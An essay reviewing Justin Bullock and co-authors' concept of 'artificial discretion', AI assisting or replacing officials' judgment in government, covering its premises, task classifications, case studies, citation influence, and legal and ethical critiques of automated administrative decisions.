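# Justin Bullock's work on artificial discretion: influence and criticism

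## What Bullock and his co-authors mean by artificial discretion

Artificial discretion is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to assist or replace the judgment that public officials use when they apply rules to cases. Software that advises a caseworker on whether to place a child in foster care would count, and so would software that issues parking tickets with no official involved. Justin Bullock, then at Texas A&M University, and two other scholars introduced the term in 2019 in public administration, the academic study of how governments carry out policy. He studies what happens to government agencies and their staff when machines can make decisions that used to need an official.

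Discretion is an official's freedom to choose how to act within the rules. No legislature can foresee every case, so officials must decide, for example, whether an applicant could find a job or whether a driver should be fined or just warned. The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who make such choices in direct contact with the public. In a 1980 book, he argued that their choices, taken together, effectively become the policy, whatever legislators intended.

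### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, asked how computers had affected these officials. Their main case is the Dutch agency that awarded student grants. Officials there once had enormous leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

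Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had judged them. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle cases but use software that leaves them few choices. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. The agency was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which software settles routine cases and the staff build systems, manage production, or deal with questions and complaints.

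Dutch traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could weigh the circumstances later. Under the system that followed, a camera photographed the number plate and a central computer sent out the fine. The fine for driving fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit was fixed, and a prosecutor could no longer reduce it on the grounds that a road sign had been missing.

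Bovens and Zouridis think that discretion moved to the system designers, who must decide what a statute's vague terms mean when they turn it into code. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court rejected.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if/then structure, which a programmer can convert into a decision tree. Conversion is much harder when a law only lists the interests that an official must weigh. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would ever follow.

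Bullock's work begins at roughly that limit. Machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent advances, derives rules from data, so nobody has to write the decision tree by hand. It might therefore handle tasks that the Dutch systems could not. In a conference paper, *Reforming Administration* (2018), Bullock foresaw a time when intelligent machines might be the best administrators of both street-level and system-level decisions. His solo essay *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy* (2019) is more guarded, and sorts tasks by their complexity and uncertainty.

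Matthew Young, Bullock and Lecy introduced the term "artificial discretion" in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), with Young as first author. Bullock and Young restated the scheme for public managers in *Risk Management in the AI Era* (2020), a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Bullock, Young and Yi-Fan Wang applied the ideas to two cases, also in 2020.

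### The argument in four premises

Young and colleagues define artificial discretion as the use of AI "to augment or automate the exercise of administrative discretion". The argument they build around that definition has four premises:

1. Discretion is the execution of tasks that require nontrivial decisions.
2. Humans and machines can therefore be compared task by task, with the unaided official as the baseline.
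3. Which of them does better depends on how much discretion the task needs.
4. AI speeds the move to system-level bureaucracy.

The argument depends heavily on premise 1. Young and colleagues treat discretion as work that somebody has to do, though one could instead think of it as a power that the law gives to an office and that its holder must answer for. Their definition doesn't require the worker to be a person, so whether to use a machine depends largely on how well it performs. Bullock's solo essay reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. According to a summary by a research chair at Université Laval, *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, he postulates that intelligence is central to discretion. If so, a sufficiently intelligent machine could at least be considered for the work.

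Premise 2 makes human officials, with all their failings, the standard of comparison. Officials make inaccurate predictions about foster placements and small business loans. Their decisions vary from one manager to the next, and with fatigue or emotional shock. Some police officers write citations unevenly across groups, some officials steer contracts to political allies, and all officials cost money. Young and colleagues list these failings so that readers will compare AI with real officials. Bullock and Young apply the same reasoning to fairness, arguing that the base case should be the observed record of the agency and its staff, "rather than an ideal state of perfect equality".

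It is sensible to compare a tool with the officials it would replace rather than with perfection, because a tool with a known error rate may still be an improvement on them. Bullock and Young add that a consistent tool can outperform a workforce as a whole even if the best officials outperform the tool. However, an official who takes advice from software falls on the artificial side of the comparison, so a result that favors "artificial discretion" does not necessarily favor automation. There is also no baseline for tasks that no official currently does. Young and colleagues concede that AI may make entirely new tasks feasible, and they expect the effects of those tasks to be the hardest to predict.

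### Sorting tasks by discretion

Premise 3 depends on being able to tell how much discretion a task requires, which Bullock and Young tie to uncertainty. If an agency can specify a task fully in advance, the person doing it exercises little or no discretion. The less the agency can foresee, the more it must leave to judgment. They also sort tasks by where they arise in government: with an individual member of staff (micro), across the units of one organisation (meso), or between the organisation and the institutions around it (macro). The more parties a task involves, the more constrained the choice becomes. The table gives their examples, adapted from the three-author article, with their recommended use of AI in the last row.

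| | Low discretion | Medium discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Data entry; issuing licences or permits | Placing children in foster care; sentencing and parole | Emergency response |
| Meso | Facilities operations | Hiring; performance management | Goal setting; strategic planning |
| Macro | Statutory obligations | Policy formulation | Crisis response and management |
| Use of AI | Automation | Decision support; predictive analytics | Generating new data; simplifying complex data; finding relationships |

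Seniority and discretion do not rise together here. Executives have routine duties, and frontline staff meet situations that no procedure covers.

Three examples from Young and colleagues illustrate the scheme. Issuing a parking ticket is a narrow task with few permissible answers, and the volume is high enough that savings on each ticket can repay the fixed cost of building a system. Young and colleagues therefore recommend automating it. A police officer who intervenes in a domestic dispute has procedures to follow but a much broader set of choices. By the scheme's logic, AI would advise the officer, perhaps by compiling the history of earlier calls to the address, and the officer would decide what to do. Policy design is complex, open-ended and largely unstructured. AI can gather data and find patterns that people would otherwise miss, but people still make the decision.

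The parking ticket is easy to classify, but the other two tasks are harder. A domestic dispute is also an emergency, and Bullock and Young put emergency response in the high-discretion column. They put policy formulation in the medium column, although the three-author article gives policy design as an example of highly complex and unstructured work. Perhaps formulation and design are different activities. But a manager deciding whether to buy a decision-support tool would get different answers depending on the label. Bullock and Young call their three-way division arbitrary and describe it as a device for explanation. It is a heuristic, so premise 3 is only as reliable as the judgment of whoever sorts the tasks.

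Bullock's solo essay classifies tasks by two dimensions, complexity and uncertainty, while the joint work mostly uses one. According to Nzobonimpa's *Artificial intelligence, task complexity and uncertainty* (2023), Bullock drew on earlier work by Perrow and by Busch and Henriksen to build a two-by-two matrix. AI should dominate tasks that are low on both dimensions and seldom depart from normal procedure, and humans should dominate tasks that are high on both. The Université Laval summary cites red-light violations and student loan applications as work where technology restricts and automates discretion, and firefighting and police encounters as work where technology can enlarge it. The essay is theoretical and reports no new data.

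The matrix has two other corners, one with high complexity and low uncertainty and one with the reverse. Nzobonimpa left both out of his adaptation to keep the task types clear-cut. That is understandable in an exposition, but plenty of government work, including much of tax assessment, is both complex and predictable, and the two corners he kept offer little guidance on it.

Bullock and Young give two reasons why humans should keep the high-discretion tasks. First, current systems cope poorly with scarce data, conflicting goals and fast-changing conditions. Second, life-and-death choices need a person whom the public can hold accountable, "whether the response is adequate or not". Better technology would weaken only the first reason. Bullock and Young expected such improvement and describe the boundary between AI and human discretion as a moving target, so their placements of tasks in 2019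 and 2020 reflect the technology of the time.

### Five criteria and the verdict on each

Young and colleagues judge performance by five criteria that the policy scholar Lester Salamon set out in 2002 for assessing any tool of government: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility.

Effectiveness is the degree to which a tool achieves its objective. Young and colleagues expect AI to often be more effective than officials at low-discretion tasks, but they say it is "currently unclear" at what level of discretion AI's effectiveness begins to decline and humans are likely to remain the better choice. They advise agencies to be cautious, especially about full automation. Because the threshold is unknown, Bullock and Young suggest that agencies decide in advance what failure rate is acceptable, counting both wrong actions and missed ones, and then run a small experiment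 comparing AI with the existing process. This would show whether AI is effective enough for one task in one agency, but not the level of discretion at which humans generally become the better choice. Without knowing that level, we can use premise 3 to predict only the direction in which AI's effectiveness changes as discretion increases.

Bullock and Young are much more confident about efficiency. They argue that AI is more efficient than people at any discrete task it can complete, however much discretion the task needs, because the cost of each additional decision approaches zero. This advantage worries them more than it pleases them. An agency short of money may choose the cheaper option and get worse results, so they recommend giving efficiency less weight than the other criteria. Their own case study also shows a limit to the cost argument. The self-driving trolleys that the city of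 Bryan, Texas, tried out from 2018 carried up to four passengers and two safety workers each. The trial was a research project, and nobody expected savings at that stage, but the near-zero cost of a machine's decisions saves little money while a person has to sit beside the machine.

Equity, in Salamon's sense, covers both equal treatment and redistribution towards disadvantaged people. Bullock and his co-authors see serious concerns here, because administrative records include prejudiced past decisions, and a system trained on them will reproduce the pattern. Bullock and Young point to tools in American criminal justice that recommended harsher decisions for black defendants than for white ones, even when other strong predictors suggested that the white defendants were more likely to reoffend. In their view, whether AI is equitable depends on how an agency builds and uses the tool, and on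 how fair its officials were before. They also warn that AI distances officials from the public, which can make it easier to use power oppressively. The 2019 article discusses this danger as "administrative evil".

Manageability is how hard a tool is to implement and run. The assessment of AI here is mixed, with more emphasis on the hazards. Automation appeals to elected politicians because it removes officials who might use their discretion in unwelcome ways. But AI is so easy to scale that it encourages overambitious projects. Private vendors may refuse to let an agency inspect what it has bought, and outsiders can learn to trick the system. A manager can ask an official to explain a decision, but may not get a useful explanation from a neural network.

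Political feasibility includes public legitimacy, and Young and colleagues say that nobody has yet determined what counts as a legitimate use at any level of discretion. Bullock and Young give examples that complicate a simple reading of the scheme. They say that replacing staff in low-discretion jobs will be highly contentious, because people lose their work and public-sector unions resist. A data tool for disaster response, a high-discretion use, displaces nobody and may meet less opposition.

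So the five criteria do not all support premise 3. Bullock and his co-authors expect effectiveness to fall as discretion rises, but efficiency stays high at every level of discretion. Equity depends mostly on data and purpose, and political resistance can be strongest where automation works best. Their recommendation to automate low-discretion tasks therefore rests on effectiveness and cost.

### Health insurance auditing and policing

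Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) took up the question that Bovens and Zouridis had left open. They asked how AI changes discretion in different forms of bureaucracy, and how the form of a bureaucracy changes its use of AI. They chose two strongly contrasting cases, health insurance auditing and policing. Health insurance auditing, which looks for improper payments, has much in common with the Dutch decision factories because it checks many claims against rules. Policing is one of the fields that Bovens and Zouridis had set aside.

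They found that AI's effect on discretion is "nonlinear and nonmonotonic as a function of bureaucratic form". Bureaucracies range from street-level agencies, whose officials decide on the spot, through screen-level agencies, whose officials work at a screen, to system-level agencies, where software handles the cases. Nonlinear means that the effect changes by different amounts across equal steps along this range, and nonmonotonic means that it rises over one part of the range and falls over another. One therefore cannot predict AI's effect in a system-level agency simply by extending the trend from street-level to screen-level agencies.

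This claim is more interesting than the usual one that computers reduce discretion, but it is harder to establish. Two agencies, treated as two data points, cannot show a reversal, because a straight line fits any two points. The finding therefore has to rest on differences within each case and on the theory that connects them. It is best treated as a hypothesis about the shape of the relationship, which a study of many agencies could test.

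The same paper contains the most careful version of premise 4. In the 2019 article, Young and colleagues wrote that advances in AI "are accelerating" the shift to system-level bureaucracy. Bullock and colleagues say only that AI "may act as an accelerant", even in organisations that previously resisted the change. The hedge is appropriate because nobody can show acceleration without knowing how fast agencies would have moved anyway. The Dutch student grants office, for example, had made most of the shift by 2002 with ordinary software and a detailed statute.

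If the prediction is right about policing, it is also in tension with the authors' advice. Under Premise 3, humans would keep doing high-discretion work, with AI supplying information. Premise 4 describes a pressure that pushes agencies past that point, and Bullock and Young identify one way this could happen. If managers punish staff for departing from a tool's recommendations, they turn decision support into automation without announcing it. Something similar had already happened to Dutch grant officers in the early 1980s, who were formally responsible for every application but in practice pressed a button.

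## How the idea spread through research on government

Most researchers who cite Bullock's work on discretion do so to support the general claim that AI is changing how officials make decisions. Few go on to sort tasks by how much discretion they require, although that part of the work contains its advice for managers.

### What citation counts can show

Exaly's *Matthew M Young* (2024), a profile page on a citation data website, listed 171 citations for nine of Young's papers on 1 February 2024. Four of the papers had 38 citations between them, including 22 for *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021), which Young wrote with Bullock and two others. The other five had 133 in total, so by this count neither the three-author article of 2019 nor the 2020 paper on bureaucratic form could have had more than 133. The total excludes Bullock's solo essay, which Young did not write.

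*Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Public Administration* (2025), a review from the University of Ljubljana, provides a comparison for the maximum of 133 citations. The reviewers collected 3,149 documents from Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and picked the 200 with the most citations per year. The cut-off was about ten a year, so a 2019 article needed roughly fifty citations by the end of 2024 to be included. The three-author article could therefore be well cited in its field, but the maximum does not show that it is.

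Timing also helped. The same search found 145 documents from 2018 and 721 from 2023, so a general article on AI and public administration published in 2019 had a fast-growing number of later authors who needed sources to cite.

The count also depends on the index used. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the 2020 paper under Bullock's name but neither of the 2019 articles, so a count based on its records would miss the two works that introduced the argument.

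Even a complete citation count would treat a field test of the framework and a passing citation as equal, so finding out whether anyone relies on artificial discretion requires reading the works that cite it. Syahbar, Fridayani and Vu (2026), who mapped 263 articles by keyword in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Governance*, similarly warn that such maps show which ideas are closely linked in the literature, but not whether scholars agree or whether the articles are any good. They add that much of the recent literature is still exploratory or conceptual.

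### What citing authors do with the idea

Behavioural researchers in public administration, who study how officials and citizens react to algorithms, make the lightest use of the three-author article. They cite it in their introductions for the claim that AI shapes the nature of bureaucratic discretion, then turn to their own question, whether officials defer too readily to a machine's advice. They also list it among warnings that automation displaces professional judgment. Young and colleagues do warn about the dangers, but they also recommend automating simple tasks, which these citations leave out.

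In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) ask how much human control the law requires when governments use AI in making decisions. They draw some of their background from Bullock's work. They take the claim that machines are more likely to complete tasks that are routine and simple from his solo essay, and a definition of discretion as "the latitude afforded individuals with delegated responsibilities to use their judgement" from the 2020 paper.

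That definition fits awkwardly with the 2019 one, which treats discretion as work that a machine might do. Latitude delegated to an individual sounds more like a power that comes with an office. Bullock co-wrote both definitions, so scholars who cite him for "discretion" may not be citing the one that makes artificial discretion possible.

Mitrou and colleagues then propose their own criteria. They want more human control in complex decisions where relevant information is unstructured, unknown in advance or missing from past data, where it is unclear which law applies, or where an agency must balance competing rights. The concern about information resembles Bullock's concern with uncertainty, but balancing rights is a legal concern with no obvious place in a matrix of complexity and uncertainty.

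They also report a pilot that shows how hard it is to label a task as routine or uncertain. A public body used AI to process housing benefit applications and support the staff who decided them. It ended the project because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate incomes in advance. Processing housing benefit looks like routine work, but much of the uncertainty came from changes in the law.

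The Ljubljana review endorses the framework but does not apply it. The reviewers agree with Bullock and colleagues that AI supports human judgment in street-level agencies and automates routine work in system-level ones. They also list the five criteria that Young and colleagues borrowed from Salamon, in the same order. But they classified 137 articles and a set of European projects by government function: internal operations, service delivery and policymaking. They did not use discretion to classify them, or test the division between street-level and system-level agencies.

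Of four works that cite Bullock's papers (by the behavioural researchers, Mitrou and colleagues, the Ljubljana reviewers and Nzobonimpa), only Nzobonimpa's uses Bullock's framework, adapting the matrix to classify tasks. The four are not a representative sample, so the share among all citing works could be higher or lower. Saxena and colleagues, who built a framework for algorithms in child welfare, also draw on public administration research about discretion.

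It may be low because Bullock and his co-authors never supplied a way to measure how much discretion a task requires. A researcher who wants to test whether AI does worse as tasks require more discretion must first create a scale, and it is much easier to cite the expectation and study something else.

### Digital, automated and artificial discretion

Artificial discretion was also one of several competing concepts from the start. Busch and Henriksen had reviewed the literature on "digital discretion" in 2018, using the term for any information technology that influences or replaces an official's judgment, from an online form to a fully automatic decision. In 2020, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to Bovens and Zouridis's earlier account of the Dutch agencies, in which system designers had taken over officials' discretion. *Automated Discretion* adds data analysts to those designers.

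One of their cases, Dutch child benefit, is a good test of the three terms. When a child is born, the municipality registers the birth and the record passes to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. The bank's computer prepares an application, which the parents check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of applications. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a risk of fraud or because the case was international and the database lacked the information. The computer later adjusts the payment when the child turns six or twelve, and parents receive a written decision only if they ask for one.

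This is plainly digital discretion, because software has replaced an official's judgment in most cases and chooses which cases an official will see.

This is also automated discretion, and Zouridis and colleagues draw attention to the people behind the software. Information managers choose the data and program the calculation. Their choices are hard to trace because the rules have accumulated in old software for years, and even the agency's IT experts cannot separate them from the rest of the process. Ministers and senior managers still formally hold the authority.

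Whether the benefits calculator is artificial discretion depends on what counts as AI. Zouridis and colleagues liken it to a Norwegian housing-aid program, quote a remark that nobody would call that program artificial intelligence, and say that their chapter does not touch on AI. Mitrou and colleagues, however, describe a first generation of AI that ran on rules people had written in advance. The calculator might just qualify by that standard, but it would still be a poor example, because working out a fixed payment from a child's age hardly requires a nontrivial decision.

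Suppose the bank replaced its fraud flags with a model trained on old cases, a change like the one the Dutch tax authority had announced for its own risk rules. All three terms would cover the new system, but each would lead researchers to different questions. Someone studying digital discretion would ask what happens to the judgment of the officials who receive the flagged files. Someone studying automated discretion would ask which analyst set the threshold and who checks the analyst. Someone studying artificial discretion would naturally ask whether the model picks out fraudulent claims better than an official would, at what cost, and how fairly.

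An advantage of Bullock's version is that a manager can carry out the comparison between an official and a machine. It is also the version in which the analyst is easiest to overlook. Zouridis and colleagues describe a group of software developers at the Dutch agency that collects fines, who work in a separate building within walking distance of the main operation. The developers have no formal power to decide anything, but they steer much of the software's development through the small changes they propose. Bullock's comparison leaves them out unless someone deliberately includes them.

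### The words that recent studies use

Researchers have not settled on any of the three terms. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, and Anastasopoulos, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, use the traditional phrase. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) write only of "discretion", which they think AI redistributes across systems of governance. They kept that word in the revised version, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026), which *Urban Governance* accepted in February 2026. Syahbar and colleagues also use the word alone, naming "automation versus discretion" as one of four tensions that need more research.

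Of the compound terms, "digital discretion" seems to have spread most widely. Ranerup and Henriksen use it in the title of a study of Swedish social services. Zouridis and colleagues titled their chapter "Automated Discretion" but end it by predicting that most discretion will soon be digital discretion. Even Bullock's biography at the IBM Center for The Business of Government lists "digital discretion" among his interests. These are only a few titles and abstracts, but they all suggest that "artificial discretion" is not a common name for the subject.

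The terms scholars use do not reliably show who agrees with whom, though. Vredenburgh does not use Bullock's term, yet she argues that an AI system in government is often best compared to a street-level bureaucrat, and frequently an indifferent one. Her comparison is closer to Bullock's picture of a machine doing an official's work than to the view of Zouridis and colleagues that the system builders are the new street-level bureaucrats. Goldsmith and Yang's idea of redistribution is closer to the view of Zouridis and colleagues.

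### Routes to practitioners

Bullock and Young's IBM Center report was the most direct way the idea reached readers outside academic journals. The Center was a suitable publisher for it. Its page on Bullock also features a report on improper payments at the US Department of Labor, a subject close to the insurance auditing that he, Young and Wang examined in 2020.

Other organisations shared shortened versions of the 2019 article. The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, reposted the abstract, in which Young and colleagues present the concept as a way to help managers decide whether and how to adopt AI. WATHI, a West African think tank, summarised the advice on which tasks to automate and which to leave to officials with AI support. It also included Young and colleagues' warning that AI can serve equity or discrimination "with equal ease". WATHI's summary thus gave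 a policy audience the practical advice that academic citations often leave out. Neither the repost nor the summary is evidence that an agency has bought, rejected or redesigned a system because of the framework.

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Bullock edited with Young and several other scholars, reached a different readership. It placed the study of public agencies beside work on regulation, economics and international politics. Bullock's own career also extended beyond the study of public agencies. He was later an affiliate associate professor at the University of Washington and a senior researcher at Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, according to a biography from the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

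### From artificial discretion to artificial general intelligence

In Bullock's later papers, the machine has a steadily larger role. In 2020 he and Kim wrote about "artificial bureaucrats". The phrase follows naturally from the 2019 definition of discretion as a kind of work, because a machine that does the work can be described as holding the job. But it fits poorly with the rest of the framework. Young and colleagues had called AI a tool of governance and judged it by Salamon's five criteria, which were designed for tools. Those criteria do not cover some of the things people expect of a bureaucrat very well, such as answering to a superior.

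Bullock, Huang and Kim wrote about machine intelligence and human control in 2022. Like the earlier work, theirs concerns what happens to a bureaucracy as machines take over more of its tasks, but control is a different standard from performance. An agency could hand its officials' tasks to machines one at a time, get a better result each time, and end up with an operation that none of its staff know how to redirect. Comparing officials with machines task by task would not reveal this problem.

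Bullock's publications moved away from discretion for a while. Those listed on dblp include *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which he wrote with 23 others on managing the risks of the most capable models, and a 2024 paper with Swati Srivastava on global governance and digital sovereignty.

Bullock returned to the idea in 2025 with Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The paper starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates society and a state too weak to govern it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. Governments could use it for surveillance and control on a scale no human workforce could manage,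 or private groups could use it to outgrow the state.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier keep much of the 2019 concept. They treat the automation of discretion as one way the balance could shift and the move towards system-level bureaucracy as another. They also keep the division into micro, meso and macro levels, but the macro level now includes democracy. The biggest change is that they assume a more capable machine. The argument for leaving the hardest tasks to officials used to rest partly on AI's weaknesses, but AGI is by definition good at those tasks, so the argument can now rest only on accountability and liberty.

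## Whether software can exercise discretion, and who answers for it

Under Premise 1, discretion is work, so a machine that does the work exercises discretion. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, instead uses the legal meaning of discretion, a power that comes with duties to the people whose cases are being decided, and concludes that software cannot exercise it. The article is about Canadian law and doesn't mention Bullock, so it is a rival account rather than a reply.

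### The legal argument against premise 1

McCann says discretion can mean either the power to choose or a careful manner of choosing, which the law demands from anyone who holds that power. An applicant usually has no right to a particular outcome, but does have a right to a decision made in that manner. The official has to reason from the factors the legislature considered relevant and from the applicant's own circumstances.

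Canadian courts have held that an official exercising discretion must stay within the power the statute grants, must not decide on a whim or in bad faith, and must not give an informed observer reason to suspect bias. The official must also actually decide, and not treat the matter as already settled by a guideline or a superior. Lawyers call a breach of that last duty "fettering".

McCann argues that an algorithm following fixed instructions has settled the case before anyone looks at it, which is fettering. If the algorithm includes some randomness, its output may vary from one run to the next, but the duty not to act on a whim rules out deciding by chance. In neither case has anyone exercised discretion, so McCann concludes that "the algorithm itself is not a site of discretion". McCann would count this lack of discretion as a separate ground for complaint even if nobody could tell the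 program's decisions from an official's and its errors fell equally on every group. The task-by-task comparison of performance that premise 2 proposes could not detect that defect.

McCann does not object to automation where the legislature has left nothing to judge. Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and the fee, and British Columbia lets its minister allocate some hunting permits by lottery. But Vancouver also has special rules for dogs with a known propensity to attack without provocation, and somebody has to judge which dogs those are. McCann argues that an agency may use an algorithm only as a tool for such decisions, and that discretion must remain with the people who choose, design and use it.

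A hypothetical example about dog adoption shows what McCann would accept. An animal welfare society asks prospective owners about their homes, their previous pets and how they would look after the dog. An algorithm recommends approval, rejection or further review, and highlights parts of the form. An employee checks the highlighted answers, reads the rest for reasons to decide otherwise, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann says the employee has exercised discretion. This might not be true if the society made the tool compulsory, or set a workload that nobody could finish without it, because employees might then stop forming their own opinions. The same software with the same outputs could therefore be acceptable in one office and not in another.

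The weak step in this argument is the choice between fixed and random procedures. A fixed procedure can still take account of everything in a file, and a model trained on data can respond to combinations of facts that its designers never thought of. Courts object to fettering because the official has refused to consider the particular case, and a program that gives the same answer every time might still consider it closely. McCann answers that an algorithm works within boundaries set in advance and doesn't refine its criteria when a case shows them to be poor. That describes a scoring tool well, but it is less obviously true of a language model, which can respond to an applicant's objections and change its answer.

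McCann's argument about commitment is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. When a statute is vague, officials give it meaning by applying it. Drawing on the legal scholar Robert Cover, McCann argues that this meaning requires people who are committed to its effects on others. The designers who build an interpretation into software never see those effects, and frontline staff may feel that the decision isn't theirs. An agency could then make thousands of decisions that nobody is committed to, even if the model is accurate.

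### What a functional definition can and cannot support

Bullock's side could reply that the 2019 definition is functional, based only on the work done. By that definition, software that decides who may adopt a dog is doing the employee's job, and the question is how well it does it. Young and colleagues take the same practical view of staffing and see no economic reason for governments to prefer human labor to machine labor.

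The reply works, but it implies that Premise 1, though a serviceable definition for comparing performance, cannot settle who may decide. If "discretion" only names a kind of work, then evidence that a machine does the work well cannot show that an agency is entitled to give the machine that work. The legal power still belongs to an office, and whoever holds the office still owes the duties. The 2019 article also still relies partly on the legal meaning, since it describes a task as an instance in which an agent uses the discretion "afforded them", which implies that someone has granted it.

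Not all lawyers agree with McCann. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, cites Bullock's solo essay among the works that favor using AI in this area. Covilla argues that software can exercise discretion that consists of finding correlations. In one example, a health authority has to inspect fruit sellers. If it finds rotten fruit, it can close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter. Officials use judgment to decide what counts as rotten and to choose the penalty. A program that finds patterns in past data could help decide where to inspect. Covilla would still require agencies to take care and give reasons, and would let courts review the decisions, with conditions that depend on how much a decision affects the person.

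Legislatures have also taken different positions. German law allows a fully automated administrative measure only if a statute authorises it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. This is close to McCann's rule. The Spanish statute on automated administration does not mention discretion, and Covilla infers that agencies may automate discretionary decisions. However, a government charter of digital rights calls for specific statutory authority. Whether software may decide such cases is partly a legislative choice that a definition of discretion cannot settle.

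### Officials who all have the same temperament

Unlike McCann, Vredenburgh is willing to compare AI systems to street-level bureaucrats. Many writers instead treat these systems as neutral sources of information or as something like policymakers. Vredenburgh worries that an agency that relies on such indifferent AI bureaucrats may end up with moral dispositions that are too uniform.

The idea of an indifferent official comes from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who studied how frontline staff approach their work. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain that Zacka values variety among these staff because officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, and some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. If one caseworker is quick to suspect fraud and another is quick to see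 hardship, each may notice what the other misses. If one program replaced both, its blind spot would affect every applicant.

This conflicts with the 2019 article's case for artificial discretion, which lists variation between managers among the failings that AI could remedy. An applicant who loses a benefit because of who handled the file has a legitimate grievance, even if the agency benefits from having staff with different temperaments. Variety helps only when colleagues see each other's decisions and can challenge them. Where they work alone and nobody compares the results, Young and colleagues are right to treat the variation as a defect.

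Schmitz and Bryson think Vredenburgh may even be too optimistic, because a system might favor its provider's interests rather than be indifferent. They also object to counting AI systems as if they were identical officials. In their view, the danger is that an agency cuts its staff until too few people remain to disagree, handle a crisis or remember how the work is done.

### Who has to answer

Young and colleagues listed weaker transparency and accountability among the possible harms of artificial discretion. They also listed a greater capacity for administrative evil, in which officials do grave harm while following normal procedure and do not see it as wrong. They feared that staff would also lose contact with the tasks they learn from.

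Young and Bullock developed the point about evil with Kim and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021). The article offers six propositions about how AI could facilitate or prevent unnecessary harm. It treats much of the danger as an information problem, in which those who give orders cannot see what those who carry them out know or do. AI could hide or reveal this information, so researchers can use the theory to check which happens as well as to condemn harm.

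Jun and Lee (2026) go further in *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil*. They draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that algorithmic governance reproduces features of totalitarian rule, such as displacing personal judgment and diffusing responsibility, through procedure instead of terror. The parallel describes how decent people might take part in harm, but not how often this happens, and most agencies that automate a form are not moving toward atrocity.

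Anastasopoulos sees the main loss as "accountable, reason-giving bureaucratic discretion". He argues that algorithmic tools govern through statistical regularities, which can obscure who is responsible and lead to unusual cases being mishandled. Telling a person who was refused a benefit that similar people were usually ineligible doesn't explain why the rule applies to her. He therefore treats the choice of which decisions to standardise as a constitutional question. He argues that decisions involving fairness, equity or rights should stay under human control, and proposes a "centaur" model in which AI supports officials without replacing them.

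Anastasopoulos's test would sort tasks differently from premise 3. Stopping a benefit payment may involve little uncertainty, which makes it a candidate for automation under Bullock's scheme, but it can leave a family without rent money. The test would flag that decision. It may also flag nearly every other one, since almost any decision about benefits, fines or permits raises some question of fairness. An agency would still need a way to tell which questions are serious enough to weigh against automation.

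Schmitz and Bryson start instead from the conditions for holding someone responsible. Bureaucracies control their staff through rewards and penalties, which work because people cannot easily stop caring about their jobs, freedom or standing. A developer can program software to respond to a penalty, but an operator can remove that response just as easily. Penalties therefore cannot reliably deter software, so it cannot bear responsibility. An agency that treats software as responsible creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people have assigned it to something that cannot bear it.

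They regard AI as more than a tool, however, because modern systems are so general and so deeply built into an organisation's work. They compare it to the procedures and records of a bureaucracy, which extend what officials can do without becoming responsible themselves. Under their framework, agencies should keep clear and just human lines of accountability, make sure people can verify the system's outputs, and use AI only where it doesn't impair the agency's legitimacy or its capacity to provide long-term stability. The people held responsible must also be able to make real choices. Otherwise they become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a machine they could not control.

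The rule about verification is the most demanding. Schmitz and Bryson say that officials can check whether a system works without understanding its internal mechanics. Their example is software that highlights points of dispute between two documents, which a reader can check by comparing the documents. They argue that such checks are always feasible as long as agencies work from laws that people can read and produce results that people can understand. That seems too strong for individual predictions. If a score predicts that a parent will harm a child, the official has nothing comparable to check it against, and the outcome may never be known. Applied strictly, their rule would keep some of the most widely discussed uses of AI out of government.

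Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* argues that AI could give officials better-informed discretion while also making them easier to hold to account. Scholars often assume that these goals conflict, because officials with more freedom make more varied decisions and auditors have no standard pattern to check them against. With AI, a social worker could review a family's history and the help available before choosing what to do, while a manager could spot decisions that depart from the agency's standards.

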